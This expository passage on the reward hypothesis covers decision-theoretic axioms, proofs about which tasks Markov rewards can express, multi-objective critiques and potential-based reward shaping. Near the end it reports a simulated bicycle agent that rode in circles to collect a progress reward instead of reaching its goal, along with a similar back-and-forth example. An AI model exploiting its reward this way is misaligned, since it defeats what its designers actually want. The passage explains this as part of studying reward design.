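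Stated precisely, the question is whether, for a given ranking of lotteries, there is a reward that ranks policies in the same way. Four of the conditions for such a reward to exist come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory of decisions under uncertainty in the 1940s.

Completeness requires that, for every pair of lotteries A and B, the agent considers A at least as good as B, B at least as good as A, or both. Someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies this requirement, because being indifferent means considering each at least as good as the other. It is violated by a judge who has no idea how to weigh justice against mercy when choosing between two sentences. Slightly improving one option can help distinguish these cases. Adding a penny to the apple should make an indifferent person choose it, while making one sentence slightly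 more merciful may leave the judge still unable to decide.

Transitivity means that someone who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above juice must also rank tea above juice. If they ranked juice above tea, they would have no favorite among the three, and a trader could keep charging them a small fee to swap each drink for one they prefer.

Independence requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed with a third in the same proportion. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana and must choose between two coins with the same probability of heads. On heads, one coin gives an apple and the other a banana, and both give chocolate on tails. The person should choose the coin with the apple, however likely tails is, since the chocolate is the same either way. In symbols, A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C,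 for any third lottery C and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1.

Continuity requires that if someone prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to them as the banana. If they rate the three at 10, 7 and 0, that gamble gives a 0.7 chance of the apple. Continuity therefore rules out any outcome so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs every ordinary benefit.

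Anyone whose preferences meet these four conditions acts as if they assigned each history a number, its utility, and ranked lotteries by average utility. The reward for a step could then be the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far, but computing it might require remembering the whole history. For example, a robot that should make exactly one cup of coffee gets a reward for the first cup and none for the second, though the two steps may look identical. Bowling and colleagues wanted a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, so they added a fifth axiom.

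This axiom is called temporal γ-indifference. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone spends Saturday at the beach or at the dentist, and whether they have to fill in a form first. In one arrangement, heads means the form and then the beach, and tails means the dentist with no form. In the other, heads means the form and then the dentist, and tails means the beach with no form. In both arrangements, the form, the beach and the dentist each have a 50% chance of occurring. When the discount factor γ is 1, the axiom requires indifference between the two arrangements.

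An impatient person would rather fill in the form before the dentist than before the beach. The axiom allows for this by changing the probabilities. If the discount for filling in the form is γ, the branch with the form gets probability 1/(1 + γ) and the other branch γ/(1 + γ), or about 0.53 and 0.47 when γ is 0.9. An experience placed before two alternatives may shrink the difference between them by the factor γ, but it may not reverse their order. Many ordinary preferences break this rule. For example, someone may prefer coffee to juice at breakfast, but prefer juice after drinking a coffee.

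### The theorem

Bowling and colleagues proved that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, reproduces it. Write u(h) for the utility of a history h, and set the utility of the empty history to 0. Let t be a single step, and let its reward r(t) be its utility when nothing follows. Applying the fifth axiom to h and the empty history, and then multiplying out the probabilities, gives

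u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Applying the same equation to each step of h in turn gives a discounted return, r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ + ⋯. Conversely, any utility with this form satisfies all five axioms, so anyone who writes down a Markov reward implicitly accepts them.

The reward is unique except for its scale, and the proof leads to a procedure for finding it. An interviewer who could ask about enough lotteries would first sort the possible steps from worst to best, then find break-even probabilities to place each step on a scale. The discount comes from comparing the utility of an experience with the utility of having it twice in a row. If having it once has a utility of 1 and having it twice has a utility of 1.9, the discount is 0.9.

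Others had done much of the groundwork for Bowling and colleagues. In 2019 Silviu Pitis analysed the usual objectives of reinforcement learning using decision theory and showed that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference that seems rational. In 2022 Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh added an axiom called memorylessness to the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Under this axiom, a shared past never changes the ranking of two futures. They showed that utility must then be a reward plus a multiple of the utility of what follows. A stronger axiom, additivity, reduces utility to a sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues proved that temporal indifference is equivalent to memorylessness if the discount may exceed 1, and to additivity if the discount always equals 1. They also extended the analysis to agents that cannot observe the full state.

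Given the theorem, whether rewards can express every goal depends on whether every goal must obey the axioms. Human behaviour often violates them, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in many experiments. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people pursue a goal is separate from the goal itself. For example, a dieter who eats cake may still have the goal of losing weight. Goals that violate the axioms are a more serious challenge when somebody might stand by them after careful thought.

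### Limits and absolute priorities

Designers often want as much as possible of one thing while keeping another within a limit. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximizes the expected total of one reward, r1, while keeping the expected total of another, r2, at or above some level. In Bowling and colleagues' example, an agent makes two moves, each left (L) or right (R). Here r1 can represent parcels delivered, and r2 a safety score whose average must not fall below zero. The histories LL and RL each deliver a parcel unsafely, so their totals (r1, r2) are (1, −1). RR is safe but delivers nothing, so its totals are (0, 1). LR is unsafe and delivers nothing.

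Compare A, an even chance of RL or RR, with B, which is LL for certain. Then mix each of them equally with RR.

| Lottery | Average r1 | Average r2 | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: half RL, half RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B: LL | 1 | −1 | No |
| Half A, half RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half B, half RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

A is preferred to B because B breaks the limit. After each is mixed with RR, both lotteries are within the limit and the one containing B delivers twice as much, so the preference reverses. Under independence, adding RR to both sides should have made no difference. It did because the extra safety brought B within the limit, which A already met.

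Continuity fails as well. Let the middle option be half LR and half RR, which averages (0, 0), and the worst option be LL. (Bowling and colleagues' printed example has RR as the worst option, but RR is within the limit, so the argument needs a history such as LL.) A gamble between A and LL breaks the limit if it includes any chance of LL, which makes it worse than the middle option. With no chance of LL, the gamble is A, which is better than the middle option. No gamble between A and LL is therefore exactly as good as the middle option.

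The best policy under the constraint is to deliver on exactly half the runs, and no reward made of r1 plus a multiple of r2 singles it out. If the multiple is below a half, the agent always delivers unsafely, and if it is above a half, the agent always plays safe. At exactly a half, the two histories score the same, and so does every mixture of them, including those that break the limit.

Bowling and colleagues argue that the goal itself is at fault. Suppose the agent tosses a coin, planning LL on heads and RR on tails. Before the toss, the plan meets the limit. After heads, only the unsafe delivery remains, with a safety score of −1. If the agent goes ahead anyway, it is justifying its choice by a safe run that would have happened had the coin landed tails. Bowling and colleagues propose a principle of sequential consistency, under which the better way to continue from a given point does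 not depend on pasts that never happened. Constrained goals violate this principle, which is implied by independence and which they think is much harder to reject than independence itself.

Some limits, however, do apply to averages. A regulator might require a company with a thousand delivery robots to maintain an acceptable average across the whole fleet. If half the robots deliver and half stay safe, the safe runs actually happen, so the plan makes sense. A defender of the axioms can answer that the company should rank histories of the fleet instead of histories of one robot. That seems right, but the resulting utility depends on what all the robots do together, so it no longer gives each robot a simple reward of its own.

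Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue from biology that independence is too strong. An animal may need to gather food while keeping its risk of death within a budget, and its best strategy may be to forage about half the time. They connect such budgets with the lethal limits on temperature, acidity and other bodily conditions. But a lethal limit differs from a risk budget because it applies to each life separately, so an animal that overheats gains nothing from having been likely to stay cool. A utility function can represent a lethal limit by ranking every history that crosses it very low. The biological case against independence is stronger where the budget applies to an average, as in a colony that can lose some of its foragers.

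Other designers want to put safety ahead of everything else, as with the Edinburgh lecture's agent that must avoid lava at all costs. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, define an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. This violates continuity but not independence. The agent then needs two numbers to rank its options. It first picks the option with the greatest probability of safety and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. In their example, an agent gives up a high reward on one side because that side carries a 10% danger, while an agent for which both directions are equally dangerous takes the one with more reward.

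Such lexicographic goals are easier to work with than constrained ones because, as with a scalar reward, there is always a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. It is less clear that people have such goals. Nearly everyone accepts a tiny risk of death to cross a road for a newspaper, which suggests that they treat death as a very large but finite penalty. A robot that gave safety absolute priority would stay on its charger whenever moving was even slightly more dangerous. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic goals may be less common in practice.

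A scalar reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment. Suppose that whenever two policies differ in their chance of disaster, they differ by at least 0.1, and that no policy earns over 20 more reward than another before any penalty. A penalty above 200 for disaster then makes the agent put safety first. But that penalty would be too small in an environment where policies differ in risk by only one in a million. A designer who wants safety to take priority in every environment therefore has a reason to reject continuity.

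### Attitudes to risk

Silver and colleagues write that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse preferences, which is true of one common kind. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the money it earns. A guaranteed £49 has a utility of 7, and an even chance of £100 or nothing has an average utility of 5, so the agent takes the £49 even though the gamble pays £50 on average. These preferences satisfy the four older axioms. To turn them into a Markov reward, the designer has to include the money earned so far in the state, because an extra pound is worth less to a richer agent.

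Other risk-averse goals depend on the spread of the whole lottery, such as maximizing the average total minus a penalty for variance. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses between receiving 0 and 1. If it always takes 1, it ends with 1 or 2, for an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of what it first received, it ends with exactly 1, with zero variance. Choosing the opposite scores higher when the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance.

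To do this, the agent has to remember its first reward. Every Markov reward has an optimal policy that needs no such memory, so no Markov reward can represent this goal. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to a violation of temporal indifference and fix it by adding the first reward to the state. A variance penalty can also violate independence. If the score is the mean total minus 3 times the variance, a certain total of 1 scores 1, and an even chance of 1 or 2 scores 0.75. If each option is mixed equally with a certain total of 5, the scores become −9 and about −6.3, which reverses the order.

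This goal looks irrational. The agent that received 1 turns down another 1 so that its total will match what it would have had with bad luck. Always taking 1 would leave it at least as well off in both cases, and better off in one. Yet some people have good reason to want a steady total. A power station operator, for example, may need exactly the planned output, and extra electricity can do harm. The goal is then to hit a target, and a utility that falls with distance from the target can express it without violating independence.

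In 1953, Maurice Allais found an example that is harder to explain away. Many people would take a certain $1 million over a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two decisions differ only in an 89% share that pays $1 million in the first decision and nothing in the second, whichever option the person takes. Independence therefore rules out this pair of choices. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites the Allais paradox as a reason to doubt that a reward can express every attitude to risk.

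Someone who defends the axiom can say that these people give certainty too much weight and should change one of their answers. Those who defend the people's choices can reply that ending up with nothing is worse after refusing a certain million. If the description of the outcome includes that regret, the choices no longer violate the axiom. But the same move can make almost any preference consistent with the axiom. If theorists may redescribe outcomes whenever an axiom fails, no counterexample can refute the reward hypothesis, but the hypothesis will also be of very little help to a designer deciding which rewards to write.

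### Several objectives and no common currency

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replied to Silver and colleagues within months. It accepts that maximizing a scalar could produce some abilities, including knowledge and imitation, but objects to reducing many objectives to one number. Silver and colleagues had proposed weighted combinations of objectives, but these can miss good compromises. Suppose three routes score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) for speed and safety. With weight w on speed and 1 − w on safety, their combined scores are 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). One of the extreme routes always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights favours the balanced one.

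A designer might still want the balanced route, since its lower total is 4 rather than 0. A single number can represent that preference if it scores each finished trip by the lower of the two totals, though the agent has to track both totals to compute it step by step. The example therefore shows that a weighted sum is not enough, but it doesn't rule out other scalars. Goals that give one objective absolute priority better support Vamplew and colleagues' argument, because no scalar utility can represent them in general.

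Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to animals, which seek food, water, company and relief from pain. The importance of each changes over time, and pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours. They conclude that no single reward signal could combine these needs. Hamidi and Deacon, though sympathetic critics, disagree on this point. They point out that having many drives doesn't by itself defeat the reward hypothesis, because a reward can depend on the animal's state and be larger for food when the animal is hungry.

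Vamplew and colleagues also argue on practical grounds that an agent with several rewards can adapt faster when priorities change. If a company wants its taxis to give more weight to energy and less to speed, an agent that learned from one combined number has only estimates of how good each action was under the old weights. An agent that kept separate estimates for energy and speed can recombine them almost at once. It can also report which trade-off it made, which helps people find out what went wrong. They also worry that Silver and colleagues present the pebble collector as a route to general intelligence without discussing what it might do to people in its way. These reasons for building agents with several rewards would hold even if a single reward could in principle express the same goal.

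The deepest difficulty arises when objectives have no common measure. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan ask how anyone would measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. If happiness and justice also lack a common measure, completeness fails and no reward can represent a goal that includes both.

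The usual defence of completeness is that an agent has to act. A taxi that must either brake hard or swerve will do one of them, and its choices over time reveal how it ranks the results. But a choice need not express a ranking, since someone torn between law and music may become a lawyer without believing that law was the better option. Similarly, a designer who cannot compare two values still has to enter a number in the reward function before the taxi can drive. The reward then records the designer's decision about how the taxi will behave, even though the designer had no view on which result was better.

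Hamidi and Deacon go further and argue that evolution produces incomparability everywhere. Grass and grasshoppers, for example, flourish in different ways, and there is no fact about which is better. They accept the reward hypothesis on its own terms and use the axioms to describe a different kind of goal-directed process, which keeps finding new ways to survive without ranking them. Whether this is a counterexample depends on whether evolution has goals. A process that prefers nothing does not have incomplete preferences, so the example is more relevant to how open-ended learning might work than to what a designer can ask of an agent.

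### *Three Dogmas* and later replies

"Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning", by Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, describes three habits of thought in the field. Researchers model environments carefully but have no standard model of an agent, they treat learning as a search that ends when the agent finds a solution, and they assume that every goal can be expressed as a reward. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want the field to abandon the first two habits. They say the third, the reward hypothesis, hardly deserves to be called a dogma, since Sutton offered it as a way to organize thinking and it led to many of the field's best results. They advise researchers to learn what the axioms require and to consider other ways of writing goals when those requirements do not fit. Abel had also helped to prove the 2023 theorem.

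The same paper notes that preferences are only one possible language for goals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) develops the idea by comparing rewards to sentences. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, just as a string of letters means nothing without a language. The meaning of a reward function is the ranking of policies it produces, so two functions that look very different can mean the same thing. For example, doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged.

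The rules that connect rewards to rankings must also be chosen. Abel and Ho describe Bowling and colleagues' rule, under which a policy must eventually stay ahead to rank higher, as a natural choice but only one of several. The rule can leave policies unranked even when every pair of finite histories has a ranking. For example, if one policy earns 1, −1, 1, −1, … and another earns 0, 1, −1, 1, −1, …, without discounting, their running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …. The lead changes at every step, so neither policy stays ahead and the rule does not rank them.

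Abel and Ho list about a dozen languages for expressing goals, including lexicographic rewards, constraints, logical formulas and small programs that compute rewards. Several can express goals that a Markov reward cannot. They suggest that the field favors Markov rewards more because they are easy to compute with than because of what they can express. Since each step's reward does not depend on earlier steps, an algorithm can work out values one step at a time, as in the grid world, without recording how the agent got there.

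## Defining a task and expressing it as a reward

Markov rewards are convenient to compute with, but they cannot express some ordinary-looking tasks. In 2021, two years before Bowling and colleagues published their theorem, Abel and colleagues looked for such tasks. They fixed an environment, described a task in it without mentioning reward, and checked whether any Markov reward could express the task.

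### Alice's two questions

Abel and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which Alice, the designer, has a task in mind, and Bob is a learner who maximizes whatever reward he receives. Alice has to settle what her task is and how to convey it to Bob. They call these the task question and the expression question. Alice might define the task with a sentence such as "balance this pole", a set of winning chess positions, or a list of good ways to behave. Reward is one possible way to convey the task to Bob.

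If the reward also defined the task, Alice could never write the wrong numbers, because whatever she wrote would be the task. Separating the task from the reward allows for mistakes, and for Alice knowing more than Bob. She may understand every detail of the environment, while he sees one square at a time and learns only from the numbers he gets. It may therefore be impossible to express her task as a reward, and defining both mathematically makes it possible to prove when this is the case.

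Abel and colleagues allow Alice only Markov rewards. These match the everyday idea that we can put a number on what something is worth now, such as the price of a solar panel. Rewards that depend on the whole history are also hard to learn from, because the number of histories grows quickly. After Bob has chosen between two actions twenty times, there are more than a million possible histories.

### Three kinds of task

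The simplest kind of task is a **set of acceptable policies**. Alice marks each deterministic policy, meaning one that prescribes a single action in each state, as acceptable or not. A reward expresses her set if every acceptable policy has a higher value from the starting state than every unacceptable one. The strict version also requires all acceptable policies to have equal value, while a looser version lets their values differ.

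If Alice wants finer distinctions, she can give an **ordering of policies**, calling some great, some good and some terrible, and leaving the rest unranked. The reward then has to reproduce each comparison she made.

With an **ordering of trajectories**, Alice ranks fixed-length sequences of states and actions rather than ways for Bob to choose his actions. She might prefer trajectories in which Bob safely reaches the flag within thirty steps and, failing that, trajectories in which he reaches a halfway point within twenty. The reward must give higher returns to the trajectories she ranks higher.

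Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals by behaviour because it leaves Bob little to work out, as does a reward that gives +1 for each prescribed action. A list of acceptable policies can also be very long. On Russell and Norvig's board, Bob chooses among four moves on each of nine squares, so there are 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic policies. The objection seems right about how designers work, but it matters less for an impossibility proof, which needs only one short list that no reward can express.

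### Two rooms and two buttons

Suppose Bob alternates between room A and room B, starting in A. Each room has a green button and a blue button, and he presses one on every visit. His choice doesn't affect which room he visits next. Alice wants him to press a different color in each room, so she accepts "green in A, blue in B" (GB) and "blue in A, green in B" (BG), and rejects GG and BB.

Her reward can depend on the room and the button. Write a(G) and a(B) for the rewards in room A, and b(G) and b(B) for those in room B. Since the buttons have no effect on where Bob goes, every policy makes the same visits at the same times. After discounting, the visits to A count for some total m and the visits to B for some total n. If γ is 0.9, m is about 5.26 and n about 4.74. The values from the start are

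V(GB) = m·a(G) + n·b(B)
V(BG) = m·a(B) + n·b(G)
V(GG) = m·a(G) + n·b(G)
V(BB) = m·a(B) + n·b(B)

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so

V(GB) + V(BG) = V(GG) + V(BB)

If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, so no reward can express Alice's task. The argument works for any discount, and Abel and colleagues show that Alice still fails if she can choose the discount or change how Bob moves between the rooms. An ordering of trajectories also fails, because the returns of the four possible two-step runs add up in the same way.

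The example also shows how the strict and loose versions of a set differ. Suppose Alice accepts everything except BB. A reward of 1 for green and 0 for blue gives GG a value of 10, GB 5.26, BG 4.74 and BB 0, which satisfies the loose version. The strict version is impossible to satisfy, because if GG, GB and BG have equal values, the equation gives BB the same value too.

One of the paper's proofs contains a more general condition. If a reward expresses a set of policies, Alice can move between any two policies in the set by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. To get from GB to BG, she has to pass through GG or BB, and she has rejected both. Every environment with at least two states and two actions has an inexpressible set, because Alice can pick two policies that differ in two states and accept only those. Abel and Ho restate the 2021 result as if this were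 true of every finite environment, which is slightly too strong. In an environment with a single state, Alice can give a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others.

The condition also rules out the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Alice accepts four policies, one for each direction, and any two of them differ on every square. Part of the problem is that Bob never visits some squares. If he starts in the bottom left corner of a dry board and always moves up, he visits only the left-hand column, so a policy that would turn right in any other column earns him the same reward.

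Abel and colleagues give a clearer example in a short article about the paper. Bob should go all the way around a block in the middle of the grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Both routes pass through every square around the block. If both are best, moving clockwise and counterclockwise must be equally good on each square, so stepping back and forth between two squares is just as good as completing the circuit. Whether Bob should move clockwise depends on which way he was already going, which can't be determined from his square alone.

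### Finding a reward, or showing that there is none

When a suitable reward exists, Alice can find it by linear programming, a standard method for solving large systems of linear inequalities. She first works out how often each policy takes each action in each state, counting later visits less because of the discount. The policy's value is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by the matching reward, as in the four lines above. Only the rewards are unknown, so the requirement that one policy beat another becomes a linear inequality in the rewards.

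A reward of 0 everywhere would make all policies tie, so Alice also has the program maximize the margin between better and worse policies. If the largest margin is above zero, the program returns the rewards; otherwise, it reports that no Markov reward can express the task in this environment.

For a set of acceptable policies, Alice only needs to check that each one beats every policy in what Abel and colleagues call the fringe, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Any unacceptable policy can be turned into a best policy by changing its action in one state at a time without lowering its value. If the best policies are in the set, the last policy before these changes enter the set is in the fringe, and it is at least as good as the original policy. Every acceptable policy beats that fringe policy, so it also beats the original. (Similar reasoning,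 starting from inside the set, shows that a best policy is in it.) With two acceptable policies on Russell and Norvig's board, the fringe has at most 54 members, and Alice can ignore the other 260,000 or so policies.

The running time grows polynomially with the size of the environment and of Alice's description. This helps when she describes a set of two policies, but less when she ranks all 262,144, because writing the description is then the hard part. The method also needs rewards that can be any number. If Alice can use only 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Abel and colleagues prove this by turning true-or-false puzzles into environments where a reward of 1 stands for "true".

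### One task in several environments

Alice may not know exactly which environment Bob will work in. If she has a list of possible environments with the same states and actions, she can put all their inequalities into one program and look for a reward that works in every environment. Sometimes no such reward exists, even though the task has a suitable reward in each environment taken separately.

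In a version of the paper's example that uses rooms and buttons, Bob starts in room A or room B at random. In the first house, the green button keeps him where he is and the blue button sends him to the other room. In the second house, the buttons are swapped. Alice wants Bob to press green in A and blue in B. In the first house, this behaviour takes him to A and keeps him there, so she can give +1 for being in A and −1 for being in B. In the second house, the same behaviour takes him to B and keeps him there, so she needs the opposite rewards, and no reward based only on which room he is in works in both houses.

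Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice must know precisely which environment Bob will inhabit. Their proof covers only rewards that depend on the state, and in this example a reward that also depends on the action would solve the problem. If Alice gives +1 for pressing green in A and blue in B, Bob behaves correctly in both houses. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on actions.

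A reward that expresses an ordering of policies in one environment may not express it in another. Suppose the buttons have no effect on where Bob goes, and Alice ranks pressing green in both rooms first, the two policies that press green in exactly one room tied for second, and pressing blue in both last. In one house, Bob spends three-quarters of his discounted time in room A, so the middle policies tie only if the extra reward for pressing green rather than blue is three times as large in B as in A. In another house, he spends a quarter of his discounted time in A, so the extra reward must be three times as large in A as in B. Each house has a suitable reward, but no single reward based on room and button works in both.

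### Random tasks and a small learning test

Abel and colleagues ran their program on random tasks to see how common the failures are. Most of their environments had four states, three actions and randomly chosen transitions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and counted how many a reward function could express. They separately varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another.

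In nearly every setting, some sets of acceptable policies could not be expressed as a reward. More sets were expressible under the loose version than under the strict one. The share of expressible sets fell as Alice accepted more policies, and it fell most clearly as the policies grew less alike. Abel and colleagues take this as evidence that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived corner cases.

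But random sets are a harsh test. Four states and three actions give 81 policies, and only a tenth of random pairs differ in just one state. The condition about changing one state at a time rules out the rest. People's tasks are not random in this way, since someone who accepts two very different ways of crossing a room will usually accept many of the mixtures in between. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often designers encounter the problem in practice.

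A second experiment tested a reward that the program had produced. Alice accepted two extremely cautious policies on the more slippery version of Russell and Norvig's board, both of which rely on slips to carry Bob past the fire. The researchers ran Q-learning with either that reward or the usual +1 and −1 for 250 episodes of ten steps each, and repeated the experiment 50 times. After each episode, they measured how closely the learned policy matched the nearer of Alice's two.

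With the designed reward, the learner soon matched one of the acceptable policies. With the usual reward, it levelled off slightly below a perfect match, because that reward makes somewhat different policies optimal. The designed reward had a large advantage, because the program wrote it from Alice's list and the learner was scored on agreement with that same list. The experiment confirms that the program works and that the familiar ±1 reward expresses a different task from Alice's, but it doesn't show that her reward is better for crossing the board.

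### Giving Bob a memory

Alice can solve the two-room example by letting Bob remember which button he pressed last. If the state includes that button, she can give him a reward of 1 whenever he presses the other one. Since he alternates between the rooms, he settles into pressing green in one and blue in the other, as she wanted. On the ring, if he remembered his last move, she could reward him for continuing in the same direction. Bowling and colleagues report that *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolved the two-room case with a simple procedure for constructing a richer state.

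As early as the 1990s, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove described an algorithm in *Rewarding Behaviors* that takes a reward for past behaviour and automatically adds to the state the information needed to compute it. Reward machines do something similar, using a small diagram to track progress. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of a miner who collects equipment, then finds gold or platinum, and earns a reward only at the market. The market looks the same either way, so the machine has to record which metal the miner found to give a reward of 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum.

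Extra memory makes learning harder, because Bob has to learn what to do in each combination of situation and memory. Remembering one button doubles the number of states in the two-room example, and remembering the last ten multiplies it by 1,024. Alice would like to add only what the task needs. If the linear program reports that no reward exists, that can be a sign that the state description is insufficient for the task, as Abel, Dabney and colleagues point out in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*.

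How much the example weakens the reward hypothesis therefore depends on who chooses the state, which Sutton doesn't specify. A designer who can freely add memory to the state can express the two-room task as a reward, but if the sensors or the learning algorithm have already fixed the state, no reward can express it.

Bowling and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through their axioms. If Bob has pressed green, Alice wants him to press blue next, and if he has pressed blue, she wants green. Her ranking of the same two futures depends on what came before, as it did for the person who prefers juice only after a coffee. Their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, rules this out. The two-room task satisfies the other four axioms, so some utility function over whole histories represents it.

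The 2021 paper's second counterexample has a different fault. Suppose Bob starts in room A and pressing blue keeps him there forever. Alice accepts only the policy "blue in A, green in B". No reward can rank it above "blue in A, blue in B", because Bob never enters B and the two policies produce identical histories. Bowling and colleagues assume that a preference between policies comes from the histories they produce, so for them this isn't a legitimate goal. Alice might still care about it if she thinks somebody could one day carry Bob into room B. But then she is concerned with an environment where that can happen, and there a reward for pressing green in B can favor her policy.

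### Beyond a single optimal policy

The theory has limits even when the search succeeds. It assumes a finite environment that Alice knows in full, but a robot arm's joint angles vary continuously, and a designer often has only a rough model of the arm. It also considers only deterministic policies. Because the test checks only how a reward ranks finished policies, Bob may still learn very slowly from a reward that passes.

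*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) addresses how reward affects learning, which Abel and colleagues deliberately set aside. Its method starts from a reward that already has the right optimal policies and searches for a replacement that is nonzero in only a few states, which may include subgoals supplied by an expert. Any policy that is optimal under the new reward must also have been optimal under the original, so the task stays the same while the rewards the agent receives during learning change.

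Rewarding each action that a policy prescribes is enough to make that policy optimal. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prefer to define a task as an ordering of all policies, because in a complex problem such as robotics nobody expects training to find the best one. The reward must therefore also rank mediocre policies correctly, since training will produce one of them.

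They prove that, by this standard, a single reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. Except in degenerate cases, it cannot rank policies by their worst score on any objective or by the number of targets they meet. It also cannot express the usual kinds of risk aversion. These results apply when the states are fixed. A designer who adds the running totals to the state can express some of these preferences, as with the agent whose utility was the square root of its money.

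Skalse and Abate also study modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could have done as well as what it did. Their example is the instruction that Bob should always be able to return to his starting state. If Alice knows the building, she can work out which doors lock behind him and penalize him for going through them. If somebody then changes the locks, her penalties apply to the wrong doors even though the instruction is the same. This is the same difficulty as in the example of the two houses with opposite wiring.

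An ordering can also be used to check an existing reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of reward alignment for practitioners, starting from the observation that a reward and a discount together rank trajectories. Suppose one run gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives 2 five steps later. With a discount of 0.9, the second run ranks higher because its discounted reward is about 1.18. With a discount of 0.8, that value falls to about 0.66, so the first run ranks higher. A designer can find out which discount matches people's preferences by asking them to rank a few runs.

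Alice could also express her goal in a formalism other than Markov rewards. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares seventeen formalisms, including multiple rewards, long-run averages and logical formulas, and adapts the two-button proof to show that several of them cannot express certain goals. Some goals cannot be expressed even by letting Alice give each complete history any score she likes. For example, she may want an outcome to happen at least half the time and not care how much more often it happens. If the score favours that outcome, Bob will try to make it as likely as possible, and if it doesn't, he has no reason to make it happen half the time. The formalisms that can express nearly everything are probably too hard to optimize in general, and Subramani and colleagues advise designers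 to choose one that suits the task.

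## The designer's objective and the reward given to the agent

A reward that ranks every policy exactly as Alice would can still be hard for Bob to learn from. If he gets +1 for a finished house and nothing before that, he may lay bricks at random for years without earning a reward. Designers usually use a single reward both to evaluate the agent's behaviour and to guide the agent as it learns or plans, and *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes these two jobs. The reward for a finished house evaluates Bob's behaviour but gives him little guidance on how to build one.

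### Rewards for progress

The most common way to give more guidance is reward shaping, in which the designer adds rewards for progress. Suppose an agent stands two steps from a goal worth +1, and the designer adds another +1 for every step that brings it closer. With a discount of 0.9, an agent that goes straight to the goal earns 1 on the first step and 2 on the second, for a return of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. An agent that steps forward and back forever earns 1 on every other step, for a return of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … ≈ 5.26, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

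In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Klassen's 2016 slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their account. The agent received a reward for approaching the goal and no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

The designer could penalize steps away from the goal, but would then have to work out how large the penalty should be. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, gave a general rule. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this bonus to the reward for each step:

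bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. This leaves −Φ(s₀) and a final term, which is zero if the run ends in a state with zero potential and shrinks towards zero if the run goes on forever. Every policy starts from the same s₀, so the bonuses change every policy's return by the same amount and don't change which policy is best.

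If the potential in the example is minus the distance to the goal, it is −2 at the start, −1 beside the goal and 0 at the goal. The first step forward then has a bonus of 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, and a step back has a bonus of 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8.

| Behaviour | Goal reward only | +1 for each step closer | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Step back and forth forever | 0 | 5.26 | 2.0 |

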